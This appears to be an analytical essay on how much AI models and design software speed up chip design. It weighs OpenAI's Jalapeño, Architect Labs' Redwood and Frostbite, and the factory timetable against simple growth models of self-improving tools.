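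One redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. Finishing in one cycle can itself reduce area. BF16, a number format common in AI, has eight significant bits, so multiplying two BF16 numbers gives a 16-bit product. Fast multipliers usually hold the unfinished product as two numbers that still have to be added, so a circuit that splits the work across two cycles at that point has to store 32 bits in between. Finishing in one cycle removes this storage, but the whole calculation has to fit into one clock period.

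Making one kind of unit 10% smaller saves a much smaller share of the chip's area. If the vector units and matrix engine together filled 40% of the main die, shrinking them by 10% would free 4% of it. OpenAI writes that the savings let the team fit more computing performance into the chip on schedule. So at least part of AI's contribution went into making the chip more capable, just as Intel's layout software made room for the 486's extra transistors.

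OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said on the company's podcast that the team took components people had already optimized and tried "just pour[ing] compute into it", as quoted in Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*. He said the models found improvements that would have taken designers weeks. This suggests that the method also saved labour, though it may not have shortened the project.

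### AlphaEvolve and AMD

Google had reported a similar change to one of its AI processors in 2025. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes an agent that uses language models to propose changes to a program. Automatic tests score each version, and the best become starting points for further changes. Google gave the agent the RTL of a heavily optimized arithmetic circuit in the matrix unit of a TPU, and the agent found bits the circuit did not need.

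Spare bits can get into a design when an engineer is cautious. Suppose a circuit multiplies four pairs of numbers between 0 and 15 and adds the products. Each product is at most 225, which fits in eight bits. A cautious engineer might allow one more bit for each of the three additions, making 11. But the sum can never exceed 900, which fits in 10 bits, so the eleventh bit is always 0 and the hardware that handles it is wasted.

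Google's chip designers confirmed that AlphaEvolve's version was correct and included it in a forthcoming TPU. But Novikov and colleagues report that synthesis software independently found the same saving later in the design process, so the finished circuit would probably have been just as small without AlphaEvolve. This objection applies less to OpenAI's 15% figure for its multiplier, because OpenAI measured the area after synthesis software had already optimized the circuit.

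The November report also describes OpenAI's work with AMD, which had already heavily optimized its flagship GPU. OpenAI's models rewrote the RTL of important blocks in that GPU and improved some of them by up to 14% on measures of power, performance and area. AMD included some of the changes in a chip that it recently sent to be manufactured. It also confirmed single-digit percentage improvements in blocks for its next flagship processor. This work largely answers another possible objection, that the original Jalapeño circuits were a new team's early drafts and easy to improve.

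OpenAI says the work took less than five months and achieved what would normally take about a year. At that rate, the models more than doubled the speed of improvement. However, the year is an estimate, and 14% is the best result rather than the average. AMD used the improvements to make its chip better, and 凤凰网 does not report that the chip went to the factory earlier.

### Broadcom, Google veterans and a blank page

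OpenAI attributes the nine months to close work between its software and hardware engineers, Broadcom's expertise, and its own models. Broadcom has long experience of turning other companies' designs into chips. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* reports that OpenAI is responsible for the core design, while Broadcom contributed knowledge of connectivity and other areas. Broadcom also handled the silicon implementation, which includes physical layout, and a third company, Celestica, worked on the boards and racks.

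Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware program, previously spent nearly nine years at Google, where he was a senior engineering director for TPUs, according to another Chinese account, 新智元's *OpenAI曝出第一颗芯片叫“辣椒”！AI自己设计，9个月流片* (2026). Several of his projects there worked with their first silicon. He had also co-founded a company that made chip-design software. The 2025 Siemens article on first-silicon success argued that companies new to chip design struggle most. OpenAI was one of these companies, but it could draw on Ho's experience.

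The design also had no older software to support. Shan and colleagues think this may have helped OpenAI, since the engineers could choose a simple architecture without worrying about compatibility. They write that the schedule shows that claims of AI speeding up chip design are real, but also that the result was no surprise, because OpenAI spent a lot of money, made pragmatic decisions and had an excellent team. Those are reasons to expect a fast project even without AI.

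Some of the speed may have come from ordinary software. OpenAI wrote parts of the design with XLS, an open-source toolkit that began at Google and generates RTL from a higher-level description. The toolkit can rearrange the circuit if an engineer wants to spread a calculation over three clock cycles instead of two. According to ServeTheHome, the team could make major changes up to the day it froze the RTL. Both XLS and AI make late changes easier. The industry roadmap had already credited modelling above RTL with a 60% productivity gain in 2005.

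AI's largest effect on Jalapeño may be on its software. OpenAI made the chip predictable and left much of the data placement and scheduling of calculations to programs, which AI could then write. Using OpenAI's Codex coding agent, the team took two months or less to get three models it had not originally planned for running fast. For selected parts of one model, the AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. In the cost estimates discussed earlier, software was 43% of a 2nm chip's budget, so savings there could matter more than a smaller multiplier.

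### A fair test of the AI's share

To isolate what AI contributed, OpenAI would need a second team to design the same chip without the models, but with the same experience, specification, budget and help from Broadcom. Nobody is likely to pay for that. Comparing Jalapeño with OpenAI's next chip would not isolate AI's contribution, because the team has learned from Jalapeño and can reuse parts of it.

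A company could run a cheaper trial inside a single project. Suppose a chip has 40 blocks that can be matched into 20 similar pairs. For each pair, the company tosses a coin to choose which block its engineers design with AI. They design the other with the best conventional optimization software and a similar computing budget, because the dispute over AlphaChip showed how much a weak comparison can make a new method look better than it is. The company then records engineering hours, including time spent checking the AI's work, along with days to completion, area and power at the same clock speed, and bugs found later.

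Even this trial would measure the time saved on individual blocks, not on the whole project. If three blocks take 10, 8 and 5 weeks and different people work on them in parallel, halving the time for the 8-week block saves the project nothing. Halving the time for the 10-week block saves only two weeks, because the 8-week block then takes the longest. A company would have to know which work was holding up the tape-out to calculate how many months the hours saved on blocks took off the project, and OpenAI has not published that for Jalapeño.

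OpenAI made the feedback claim directly in its June announcement, saying that the models it serves to users are helping to improve the hardware that will run future models. But while OpenAI was designing Jalapeño, those models ran on other companies' chips, mostly Nvidia's. By August 2026 the second generation was "deep in development", but OpenAI had not yet deployed the first. Most of the second chip's design work must therefore have run on other hardware too. Jalapeño can help with the third generation, since an AI agent that designs circuits relies on inference, which the chip was built to run.

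### Redwood, designed in under two weeks

OpenAI's models assisted an experienced team. In August 2026 the start-up Architect Labs announced Redwood, an AI accelerator on which people did much less of the work. Two human architects wrote the specification, and the company's AI system wrote all the RTL, the test environments, the formal proofs and the software needed to run AI models on the design in under two weeks.

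*Redwood* (2026), the company's paper, describes the process as having no human intervention below the specification. People still make the other decisions, which the two-week figure excludes, as does the nine-month figure for Jalapeño. The two weeks also exclude the labour of building the AI system, much as the labour counted for Intel's 486 excluded the work of the programmers who built its tools. A company that uses the same system for many chips can spread that labour over all of them.

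A small version, Redwood Nano, runs on an FPGA at 250 MHz and can answer prompts with open models such as Qwen. Architect Labs reports that the first version it loaded onto the FPGA contained no bugs and that its tests had covered more than 95% of every block. Coverage measures how much of a design the tests exercised, so it can be high even if the tests do not check the right things. Running real models on the FPGA is better evidence because it exercises the hardware and software together.

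The performance claims are weaker. Architect Labs claims that Redwood has 1.75 times the throughput of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots, at a little over half the power. The Jetson figures are measurements, but the Redwood figures are projections of how it would perform if Samsung made it with an 8nm process. An FPGA is good for counting the clock cycles a program needs, but much less useful for predicting the clock speed and power of a finished chip, which depend on the actual cells and wires. Peddie, in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, calls the project a prototype and a projection, which seems right.

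Architect Labs says it can change the specification and have new, fully checked hardware running on the FPGA in under 48 hours. The figure excludes runs on the complete system, whose speed depends on conventional design software. Academic agents also spend much of their time running such software. The agents in Itoh and Kadomoto's project ran 115 RTL simulations and 40 FPGA implementations, but only four tests on the physical board. If AI makes writing RTL very fast, conventional software takes up a larger share of the schedule, and faster computers become more useful again.

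The company calls its approach a recursive self-improvement loop. Redwood Nano runs models with a few billion parameters for robots, drones and similar devices, but a system that designs accelerators probably needs much larger models. Redwood is evidence that AI can design hardware for AI, but the loop is complete only when such hardware runs the system that designs the next version.

### Frostbite, an agent-designed processor

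People chose Redwood's architecture, but Architect Labs gave that job to its agents too for Frostbite, a general-purpose processor it announced on 18 November 2026. According to TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026), people chose 25 test programs, and the agents started without an existing design. The agents read research papers, compared ideas in simple Python models and settled on interaction nets, a way of representing programs that dates from 1990.

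An interaction net represents a program as a graph, and the computer runs the program by repeatedly rewriting pairs of connected nodes. In the calculation (2 + 3) × (4 + 5), the two additions do not depend on each other, so the hardware can do them in either order or at the same time, and then multiply 5 by 9. The connections in the graph show which operations can safely overlap. A conventional program lists its operations in sequence, so a fast processor needs complicated circuits to work this out.

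The possible gain depends on the program. Architect Labs' *Introducing Frostbite* (2026) gives the example of placing five queens on a five-by-five chessboard so that none attacks another. The calculation takes 3,183 rewrites, but the longest chain in which each rewrite must wait for the one before it has only 262. On average, about 12 rewrites can therefore run at once, so unlimited hardware could finish at most about 12 times as fast as hardware that did one at a time.

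The agents' first plan for the chip was 141 pages long. The team deleted it after the first RTL showed that many of its numbers were badly wrong. Groups of agents then proposed changes in parallel and tested them on a fast software model of the whole chip. One change that nobody had asked for lets idle parts of the processor take work from busy parts nearby, or switch off if there is none.

The agents could tune the design on ten of the 25 programs, and the company kept the other 15 for the final test. Frostbite's performance per watt compared with a conventional processor core was:

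| Programs | Advantage |
|---|---|
| 10 used for tuning | 6.02 times |
| 15 held back | 3.83 times |
| All 25 | 4.59 times |

The overall figure is a geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very large ratios. The 3.83 is the better guide to how Frostbite would handle new programs, and it's impressive that so much of the advantage remained. But Architect Labs does not name the rival core, which TechSpot describes as a simple design like the small cores that phones use for background tasks. Three of the test programs are also versions 64 times smaller than the originals. Small problems may favour Frostbite, which keeps data in small memories beside the circuits that use it, over a processor that devotes area and power to large caches.

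Frostbite has a final layout, but nobody has manufactured it, so its power figures come from models. It can't run existing programs for Intel or Arm processors, and programmers have to use Vine, a new language that compiles to interaction nets. A company that adopted Frostbite would save design work on the processor but would have to do a lot of software work.

### Which designs became chips

Agents that produce a chip layout are no longer rare. *ASIC-Agent* (2025) describes a system with one agent for verification, another for layout, and a third that fits the result into a standard frame used by chip programs for open-source projects. This last step brings the design close to manufacture. *CHIA* (2026), a framework for research on AI-driven hardware design, cites a follow-up by Krishna and colleagues in which an agent built an inference accelerator in 80 hours. *From Seed to BLOOM* (2026)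 describes agents that improve a more complex kind of processor, which can execute instructions out of order.

The manufactured examples are older and simpler. *Chip-Chat* (Blocklove, Garg and colleagues, 2023) describes an 8-bit processor that an engineer designed in conversation with GPT-4. GPT-4 wrote all the hardware code, and the team sent the design to be manufactured. *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (Shuyao Cheng, Jin and colleagues, 2023) used a learning algorithm, not a language model, to work out a processor's logic in five hours from examples of inputs and correct outputs. The manufactured chip ran Linux and performed about as well as Intel's 486SX, a cheaper version of the 486. Because someone had to supply the correct outputs, the method produced a circuit whose behaviour was already known.

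| Design | What people provided | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit processor, 2023 | conversation with GPT-4 | sent to be manufactured |
| 486-class processor, 2023 | examples of inputs and outputs | working chip |
| Small processor by Krishna and colleagues, 2026 | 219-word requirements document | layout |
| Redwood Nano, 2026 | architectural specification | FPGA |
| Frostbite, 2026 | test programs | layout |
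| Jalapeño, 2025 tape-out | architecture and much of the design | working chips |

Progress has still been quick. In 2024, according to AInauten's *AI Agent Designs a RISC-V CPU Core From Scratch*, language models could design chips for tasks such as rolling dice, but often made mistakes. In 2026, Krishna and colleagues' agent designed a processor that scored about the same on a standard benchmark as an Intel laptop processor they date to 2011. But the agent's processor measures only 70 by 70 micrometres. Jalapeño's main die is roughly 850 square millimetres, about as large as a factory can print in one piece, and could hold more than 170,000 copies of that processor. Most of the difficulties of designing a big chip, such as long wires, power supply and blocks that interfere with each other, barely arise at the smaller size.

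### Companies founded to close the loop

Architect Labs had raised $24 million by June 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and planned to design chips with AI developers, robotics start-ups and cloud companies. Its chief executive, Ebrahim Hussain, argued that companies should rethink the whole design process because AI agents don't fit well into methods made for people. Redwood and Frostbite are substantial results for such a young company. They support its claim about how quickly AI can produce and check a design, but customers will also want to see results from manufactured chips.

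Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who led the work on AlphaChip at Google, founded Ricursive Intelligence in 2025 with the same aim, which the company's name reflects. They want to build AI that designs chips. Those chips would run better AI, which would then design better chips. Their best evidence that they can do this is AlphaChip, but it belongs to Google, predates the company and handles only one step of chip design.

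## Whether design or manufacturing set the pace

The loop that Goldie and Mirhoseini hope to close runs through a factory on every turn. A chip can't go on sale until both its design and its manufacturing process are ready, so the slower of the two sets the date:

```
launch = later of (design finished, process ready) + time to make and test the chip
```

Suppose a factory introduces a new process every 24 months, and a team that starts work when one process arrives needs 20 months to design a chip for the next. If better software cuts the design time to 10 months, the chip still can't be made until the next process arrives, so the launch date doesn't change. If worse software raises the design time to 40 months, the chip is 16 months late. So design tools can be essential to progress even when improving them further would not speed it up.

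### The factory timetable

TSMC publishes the introduction years for most of its processes. SemiWiki's *TSMC Logic Technology Wiki* adds the date for 20nm, and TSMC (2025) announced the plan for A14, the generation after 2nm.

| Process | Year | Years since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 40nm | 2008 | |
| 28nm | 2011 | 3 |
| 20nm | 2014 | 3 |
| 7nm | 2018 | 4 |
| 5nm | 2020 | 2 |
| 3nm | 2022 | 2 |
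| 2nm | late 2025 | 3 |
| A14 | planned for 2028 | about 3 |

The four years before 7nm also included a 16nm process, so the usual gap is two to three years.

The industry roadmap had projected a new generation of semiconductor technology every three years, but companies had recently moved to about two, Robert Doering of Texas Instruments said at a symposium recorded in the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004). He attributed the change purely to competition and suggested that the roadmap's dates had given companies a target to beat. He also thought two years was about the shortest time in which the industry could complete the research and development for a generation.

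A regular timetable is weak evidence by itself, because manufacturers could have timed new processes to suit their customers' designs. But a foundry, which makes chips for other companies, can't start volume production without a finished design, so at least one customer must have had a design ready when TSMC began making 5nm chips in 2020. The fastest design teams probably weren't delaying TSMC, though slower ones may have started using the process years later.

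Some of the delays clearly came from manufacturing. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints finer patterns by using light of a much shorter wavelength, arrived late, and better layout software would not have produced the machines any sooner. Doering expected that a commercial EUV system might exist by 2008 or earlier. According to SemiWiki, TSMC first used EUV in an improved version of its 7nm process, which came out a decade or more later.

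In *Long-Term Productivity Mechanisms of the Semiconductor Industry*, Goodall, Fandel and Huff attribute the rise in transistor density almost entirely to lithography, with a smaller contribution from cleverer layouts. They worked for International SEMATECH, a manufacturing consortium, so they may have understood manufacturing better than design. But they complained that design tools were falling far behind the complexity of chips, and warned that this could slow the improvement in layouts.

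ITRS's *Design* (2001) calls "fill the fab" the rallying cry of design technology. Factories cost so much that their owners need a steady supply of products to pay for them, and the roadmap's design group saw design tools as a way to provide that supply. The slogan suggests that manufacturing capacity came first and designers had to find uses for it. Its use as a rallying cry also suggests that designers were struggling to keep the factories busy.

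### The density shortfall after 2007

There is direct evidence that products did not use all the transistor density that factories could provide. ITRS's *System Drivers Abstract* (2013) reports that lithography still allowed density to double with each generation, but density in actual products had grown only 1.6-fold per generation since 2007. After three generations, products would be 1.6³ = 4.1 times as dense instead of 2³ = 8 times, or about half as dense as lithography allowed. Chan, Kahng and colleagues, in *The ITRS MPU and SOC System Drivers*, date the start of the gap to 2008. They based their work partly on reports from Chipworks, a firm that analyses the structure of commercial chips.

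This shortfall differs from the design productivity gap, because filling a chip with memory or making a smaller chip doesn't spread the transistors further apart. Time pressure can, because a looser layout is easier to wire and finish on time. Chan and colleagues include this effect in a 24% overhead for combining the parts of a processor. But their forecast keeps that overhead constant, so time pressure doesn't contribute to the widening of the gap.

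The roadmap lists several causes together, including lithography, reliability, variation between chips and overcautious analysis. Kahng, in *Lithography-Induced Limits to Scaling of Design Quality*, gives examples that help to separate them:

| Cause | Example | Where the problem lies |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on printing | a one-bit memory element shrinks by 16% to 50%, depending on the printing method | manufacturing |
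| Thin copper wires | higher resistance, harder to make | manufacturing |
| Safety margins | cutting one set of margins by 40% reduces cell area by 13% | both |
| New layout rules | a commercial program fixes 74% of violations of one rule | both |
| Cautious calculations | wires last 1.7 to 2.8 times as long as the usual estimate | design methods |

The printing example is the clearest case of a manufacturing limit. When two features are too close together to print at once, the factory prints them in separate exposures, which restricts the shapes designers can use. From 20nm to 14nm, the memory element shrinks to 84% of its old area with two exposures and 59% with three. EUV needs only one exposure and shrinks it to 50%, so only EUV doubles the density. Three exposures increase density 1.7-fold, close to the 1.6-fold growth in real products. But multiple exposures can't explain how the gap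 began at TSMC, which didn't use them in production until 20nm, in 2014.

The layout rule shows that design and manufacturing can share the blame. From 20nm onwards, the limits of printing required certain regions of a chip to be wider than the smallest standard cells, so software could no longer put a small cell between two cells of a different type. In the worst case, a commercial program fixed only 36% of the violations, while a method that Kahng developed with a colleague fixed at least 97% in every test. The space lost to the remaining violations was therefore partly due to the software.

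Cautious calculations are more clearly a matter of design. The insulation between two neighbouring wires is under stress when they carry opposite signals, and the usual method assumes that they always do. Calculations based on how often the signals actually differ gave the longer lifetimes in the table. Some of the space engineers left between wires for reliability was probably unnecessary.

Cutting margins could matter more. A 13% reduction in cell area raises density by 15%, and products needed 25% more density per generation to double density instead of increasing it 1.6-fold. Cutting the margins would have closed about 60% of one generation's shortfall, but the gain could not be repeated in every generation. The 13% figure comes from a study of older processes, 90nm and 65nm.

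Kahng thinks that weaknesses in design methods and tools may well outweigh the effects of lithography. That is possible, but the roadmap's revisions give a reason for doubt. The roadmap measures the spacing of metal wires by the half-pitch, which is half the distance between the centres of adjacent wires. The 2011 edition forecast a half-pitch of 27nm for 2013, but in 2013 the roadmap changed that figure to 40nm. Since area depends on the square of the spacing, the same circuit takes up about 2.2 times as much space at the wider spacing, which is slightly more than the whole shortfall over three generations. If the group calculated the available density from its older forecast, wider wire spacing could account for most of the gap.

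The forecast model divides the blame differently. For the logic in processors, Chan and colleagues use two overheads that each grow by 12% per generation:

```
2 ÷ (1.12 × 1.12) = 1.59
```

One factor in the model represents margins for reliability and variation, and the other represents supporting circuits, such as graphics and network connections, which take up about 30% of a processor. Chan and colleagues couldn't find out how many transistors these circuits contained, so they treated the space as overhead even though the circuits do useful work. The two factors' equal growth rates look assumed rather than measured, so the model is not good evidence of how much each cause contributed.

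ITRS suggested that design techniques could recover one generation of density in processors between 2013 and 2019, a projection it called optimistic. One generation was by then a 1.6-fold gain, or about 8% a year over six years. The group expected the spacing of wires to shrink on a three-year cycle instead of a two-year one during much of that period, so some of the gain from design would only make up for slower manufacturing.

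New manufacturing processes now offer much less than a doubling of density. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm N2 process node enters production this year* (2025), TSMC says a typical mixed chip is 1.15 times as dense on N2 as on N3E, a version of its 3nm process. At that rate, density takes five generations to double, and even a design team that wasted no space could do little about this.

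### Clock speeds and pipelining

Design had a larger effect on clock speed than manufacturing did. For years the roadmap had clock speeds doubling with each two-year generation, or growing 41% a year. Kahng attributes the growth to faster transistors, which improved by 17% a year, and to pipelining, a design technique that splits each operation into shorter steps so that the clock can run faster. Since 1.41 ÷ 1.17 = 1.21, pipelining contributed about 21% a year.

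Eventually, designers could not usefully split the pipeline into more steps, and clock speeds rose only as fast as transistors improved. Then power became the limit, at about 150 watts for a desktop processor and 3 watts for a phone processor. The roadmap lowered its growth rate to 8% a year and later to 4%. Design tools had helped engineers build deeply pipelined processors, but faster tools would not have made further pipelining useful.

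### Halving the design time of a Tesla chip

Tesla released an unusually complete schedule for the self-driving chip that it put into its cars in 2019. WikiChip's *FSD Chip* and Perspectives' *Tesla Full Self Driving ASIC* give the same main dates:

| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Design | February 2016 to August 2017 | 18 |
| Manufacture of the first version | August to December 2017 | 4 |
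| Testing and revision | December 2017 to April 2018 | 4 |
| Manufacture and approval of the second version | April to July 2018 | 3 |
| Production, software and installation in new cars | July 2018 to March 2019 | 8 |

The project took 37 months. Halving the design time would have saved nine months, or 24% of the total, so the first cars with the chip could have shipped in June 2018. Even if the design had taken no time, the other stages would still have taken 19 months.

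The nine-month saving also depends on the software. Tesla had its full software running on the chip in December 2018, a year after the first chips arrived. If the programmers needed a working chip for all of that year, an earlier chip would have let them finish earlier. But if the software would have taken until December 2018 anyway, the cars would still have shipped in March 2019.

Getting the chip right the first time might have saved nearly as much time. The first version worked, but Tesla changed it and needed seven months to test, revise and approve the chip. Better verification could have removed part of that delay, but Tesla would still have had to approve the first version for production.

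The stages after design do not seem to be getting shorter. *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Is for Optimus, Not Your Car* (Faisal, 2026) dates the tape-out of Tesla's newer AI5 chip to April 2026. *테슬라, AI5 칩 내년 중반 양산⋯삼성 파운드리 반등 기대감* (황, 2026) reports that Elon Musk expects high-volume production around the middle of 2027, and *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the second quarter. Those dates are 12 to 15 months after tape-out, compared with 11 months for the earlier chip. AI5 uses a 2nm process, which is harder to manufacture, and high-volume production may be a stricter standard than approval. Jalapeño will also have taken about 13 months from tape-out to first use, longer than the nine months OpenAI counts as design.

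Finishing a chip early became less valuable as growth in clock speeds slowed. In 2001 the ITRS gave a rough rule that a week of design time was worth about 1% of clock speed, because competitors' chips kept getting faster. By that rule, nine months were worth almost 40%. Once clock speeds were rising by only 4% a year, nine months were worth about 3%. That figure understates the total benefit of an early launch, because other kinds of performance kept improving faster.

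Finishing the Tesla chip sooner would not have brought forward the next process generation. Samsung made it on an already mature 14nm process, which Tesla chose for its cost and the ready-made circuit blocks available for it. TSMC would still have introduced 7nm in 2018 and 5nm in 2020, because those dates depended on work in factories and laboratories.

A company that wants to launch a chip as soon as a new process is ready for volume production has to start 29 months ahead if design takes 18 months and manufacture and testing take 11. If it halves the design time, it can start 20 months ahead and still launch on the same day. It saves labour and can base the design on newer information about what customers want, which matters a great deal in AI. It could also use the extra time to design another chip for the old process. A team that makes one product after another would finish about four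 in ten years if each took 28 months, compared with about three if each took 37.

### Companies without factories

A new product made on an old manufacturing process can still be a big improvement. Running the same software, Tesla's new computer processed 21 times as many camera frames per second as the one it replaced and used about 25% more power, according to Tesla figures reported by WikiChip. That is roughly 17 times as much work per unit of energy. Most of the gain presumably came from designing the chip for a single task. A company can make that change only once, because the next version has to improve on a chip that is already specialized.

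A carmaker could do this because it didn't need its own chip factory. The foundry gives its customers geometric rules, along with models of how its transistors and wires behave, and their software uses these to produce a layout the factory can make. The designers often never meet the people who run the production line. The roadmap's 1993 entry for place and route reflects the same shift.

Because of this separation, designers can't see the production line and have to trust the foundry's models, which must cover a wide range of conditions. ITRS lists foundry models among the possible causes of the density shortfall. Some of the available density may therefore go unused because many companies design chips for the same factory.

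Changes in manufacturing, as well as design software, helped companies without factories to grow. At the symposium published by the National Research Council, George Scalise of the Semiconductor Industry Association said that only a few traditional manufacturers could still afford to build new factories. Foundries were investing about 100% of their revenue in capacity, compared with the 23% that manufacturers usually needed to keep up with the market's growth, and prices were falling as a result. Foundries could already handle nearly 20% of the world's chip production. Scalise also agreed with another participant that equipment makers had helped by selling foundries complete sets of machines and processes. A company without a factory needed both software to produce a layout and a foundry willing to make the chip.

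Having more companies design chips doesn't make transistors shrink faster, but it can speed up progress by other measures. For someone who needs to process camera images or run an AI model, a specialized chip can bring an improvement that would otherwise have taken several process generations. If only factory owners had been able to design advanced chips, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI would have had to persuade one of them to design their chips, and some of those chips would probably have appeared later or not at all.

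Manufacturing also limits this variety. Masks cost the same whether a company makes a thousand chips or a hundred million, so a new process helps products with small markets least. Doering predicted that small-volume chips made on the newest processes would eventually cost more than their predecessors.

Variety may also have affected the factory timetable indirectly, through research budgets. Doering said the industry spent about 15% of its sales on research and development. If better design tools led to new products that raised sales by 10%, and companies kept spending the same share, research budgets would also rise by 10%. But if two years was already close to the minimum time for a generation, the extra money would have done more to prevent delays than to shorten the timetable.

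## When better design tools would make progress accelerate

Faster computers would not necessarily shorten design projects, even if factories could make any chip on the day its design was finished. Engineers use each new generation of computers to design a larger chip, which takes more computation.

### How running time grows

Suppose a design program's running time is proportional to N^a, where *N* is the number of gates in the circuit. If *a* is 1, a circuit twice as large takes twice as long, and if *a* is 2, it takes four times as long. If computers also double in speed whenever circuits double in size, the running time changes in each generation by a factor of

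```
2^a ÷ 2 = 2^(a−1)
```

Over ten generations, the circuit becomes 1,024 times as large, and so does the computer's speed. A job that took eight hours at the start changes as follows:

| *a* | Factor per generation | Factor after ten generations | Running time at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 hours |
| 1.3 | 1.23 | 8 | 64 hours |
| 2 | 2 | 1,024 | 341 days |

These exponents are illustrative, not measured from real programs. But *a* is unlikely to be below 1 for a whole chip, because the program has to read every gate at least once. So if chips grow as fast as computers speed up, faster computers can at best keep the running time constant. If *a* were 3, as IBM feared for fault simulation, the job would take about a million times as long after ten generations.

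Each clock cycle of a chip twice as large takes about twice as long to simulate, and if the larger chip also needs twice as many test cycles, the total work quadruples. *RTeAAL Sim* (2026) measured the effect of chip size on simulation speed by enlarging a test chip from one processor core to 24. Some versions of its simulator slowed down almost in proportion to the chip's size. Another version scaled worse because the computer increasingly had to wait for its next instructions, and the rate of these stalls rose from 48.2% to 81.4%. The exponent relating simulation time to chip size therefore depends on how the program uses the computer as well as on the problem.

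### Keeping the exponent down

The time needed to search for the best possible layout does not grow as a fixed power of the circuit's size. Going from 10 cells in a row to 20 multiplies the number of possible orders by 670 billion. Heuristics such as TimberWolf's avoid most of this work. The time TimberWolf took per change did not depend on the circuit's size. With a fixed number of changes per cell, the running time therefore grows only in proportion to the circuit's size, though the layout may be further from the best one.

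Engineers can also reduce the work by dividing the chip into blocks. A program with *a* = 2 needs 10^12 units of work for a million cells, but only 10^10 if the chip is divided into 100 blocks of 10,000 cells, because each block needs 10^8. If the blocks stay that size as chips grow, the total work grows in proportion to the number of cells, and the effective exponent falls from 2 to 1.

Someone has to decide where to divide a chip into blocks, and a program working on one block can't fix a slow path that runs through several. Smaller blocks create more boundaries to manage, so engineers want larger ones. SemiWiki concluded from a panel discussion that design software would have to handle blocks of 20 to 30 million cells to keep pace with Moore's law.

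Parallel machines do not reduce the total work, but they shorten the wait if companies add processors as chips grow. In *Parallelizing CAD*, Catanzaro, Keutzer and Su (2008) argued that design software had to become parallel because single processors were no longer improving as quickly. They warned that converting programs piecemeal would not be worth the effort. Betz (2020), in *Parallel CAD for FPGAs*, describes the first commercial parallel placement program for FPGAs, which dates from 2008.

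The gains have limits. *An Open-Source Fast Parallel Routing Approach for Commercial FPGAs* (2024) found that its program ran faster with more processor threads, but the improvement levelled off at about 32. Even a full 32-fold speedup would offset only five generations of growth at *a* = 2. *Characterizing and Optimizing EDA Flows for the Cloud* (2021) found that placement and routing in a commercial set of tools often had to fetch data from slower memory. It warned that renting more processors might not bring the expected benefit.

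Programmers also deliberately use some of the added speed to run more complex algorithms. A program that considers more possibilities may produce a better chip without finishing any sooner. Horowitz (2023) writes in *Life Post Moore's Law* that many people accept more complex algorithms because they expect future computers to be able to run them, but that the trend behind this expectation has broken down.

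### Work that stays human

When one step gets faster, the others take up a larger share of the total time. The FPGA placement program in *Multi-Electrostatic FPGA Placement Considering SLICEL-SLICEM Heterogeneity, Clock Feasibility, and Timing Optimization* (2023) runs its main step on a GPU. With the GPU, moving the components to permitted positions took 53% of the total time. The main step and miscellaneous tasks, such as reading files, each took about half of the rest, so making the main step instantaneous would save less than a quarter of the total.

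The same arithmetic, known in computing as Amdahl's law, applies to people. Suppose a project takes 20 months, and its schedule consists of 16 months of waiting for software and four months of human decisions that nobody can make in the meantime. Three successive tenfold improvements in the software have very different effects:

| Software speed | Waiting for software | Human work | Total | Saved by this step |
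|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 months | 4 months | 20 months | |
| 10 | 1.6 months | 4 months | 5.6 months | 14.4 months |
| 100 | 0.16 months | 4 months | 4.16 months | 1.44 months |
| 1,000 | 0.016 months | 4 months | 4.016 months | 0.144 months |

Each tenfold improvement in the software saves a tenth as much time as the one before, and the project can never take less than the four months of people's work. If people's work instead takes 16 months and the software takes four, the first tenfold improvement saves only 3.6 months.

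The minimum time falls only when software takes over some of the human work. In the project with four months of human decisions, automating half of that work would lower the minimum to two months. AI agents that write and test RTL could therefore matter more than another fast placement program, provided engineers don't spend the saved time checking the agents' work.

### A growth equation

These calculations describe one project at a time. To describe how tools help people build better tools, economists use equations like this one:

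```
dA/dt = k × L × A^φ
```

*A* is design capability, such as designer productivity, and dA/dt is how quickly it improves. *L* is the human labour spent improving it, including that of people who write design software. The constant *k* sets the scale, and φ measures how much existing capability helps people create more. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, traces a more general version of this equation to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones.

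If the number of people stays the same, each doubling of *A* takes 2^(1−φ) times as long as the one before. Starting with a doubling that takes 24 months gives:

| φ | Second doubling | Third doubling | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 34 months | 48 months | 150 years |
| 1 | 24 months | 24 months | 20 years |
| 1.5 | 17 months | 12 months | 6.6 years |

Better tools help create better tools whenever φ is above 0. But if φ is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as capability rises, because improvements get harder to find faster than better tools can compensate. The rate stays constant when φ is exactly 1, which gives exponential growth, and rises only when φ is above 1. In the last row, the equation predicts infinitely many doublings in less than seven years, so it must stop describing reality before then.

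In practice, the number of people has not stayed the same. For *A* to grow at a steady percentage rate while *L* also grows, the exponent has to be

φ = 1 − (growth rate of L ÷ growth rate of A)

If capability grows by 30% a year and labour by 6%, both compounded continuously, then φ is 0.8. If hiring stopped, capability would at first still grow by 30% a year, but the rate would fall to 19% once capability had risen tenfold and to 7.5% once it had risen a thousandfold.

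Steady exponential growth doesn't show that φ is 1 or more. If φ were that high, the growth rate should have risen as the workforce grew, unless something else had reduced *k*. Bloom and colleagues found an 18-fold increase in research effort, which gives a φ of about 0.8 for chip density if density doubled every two years. However, their research effort figure combines design with manufacturing.

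### Hillis and Kurzweil

In *Close to the Singularity* (1995), Danny Hillis described the "autocatalytic effect of fast computers, which let us design better and faster computers faster". An autocatalytic reaction is sped up by its own product. This effect only requires φ to be above 0. Hillis also thought that technological change was speeding up, which would require either more people or a φ above 1, but he gave no figures for chip design.

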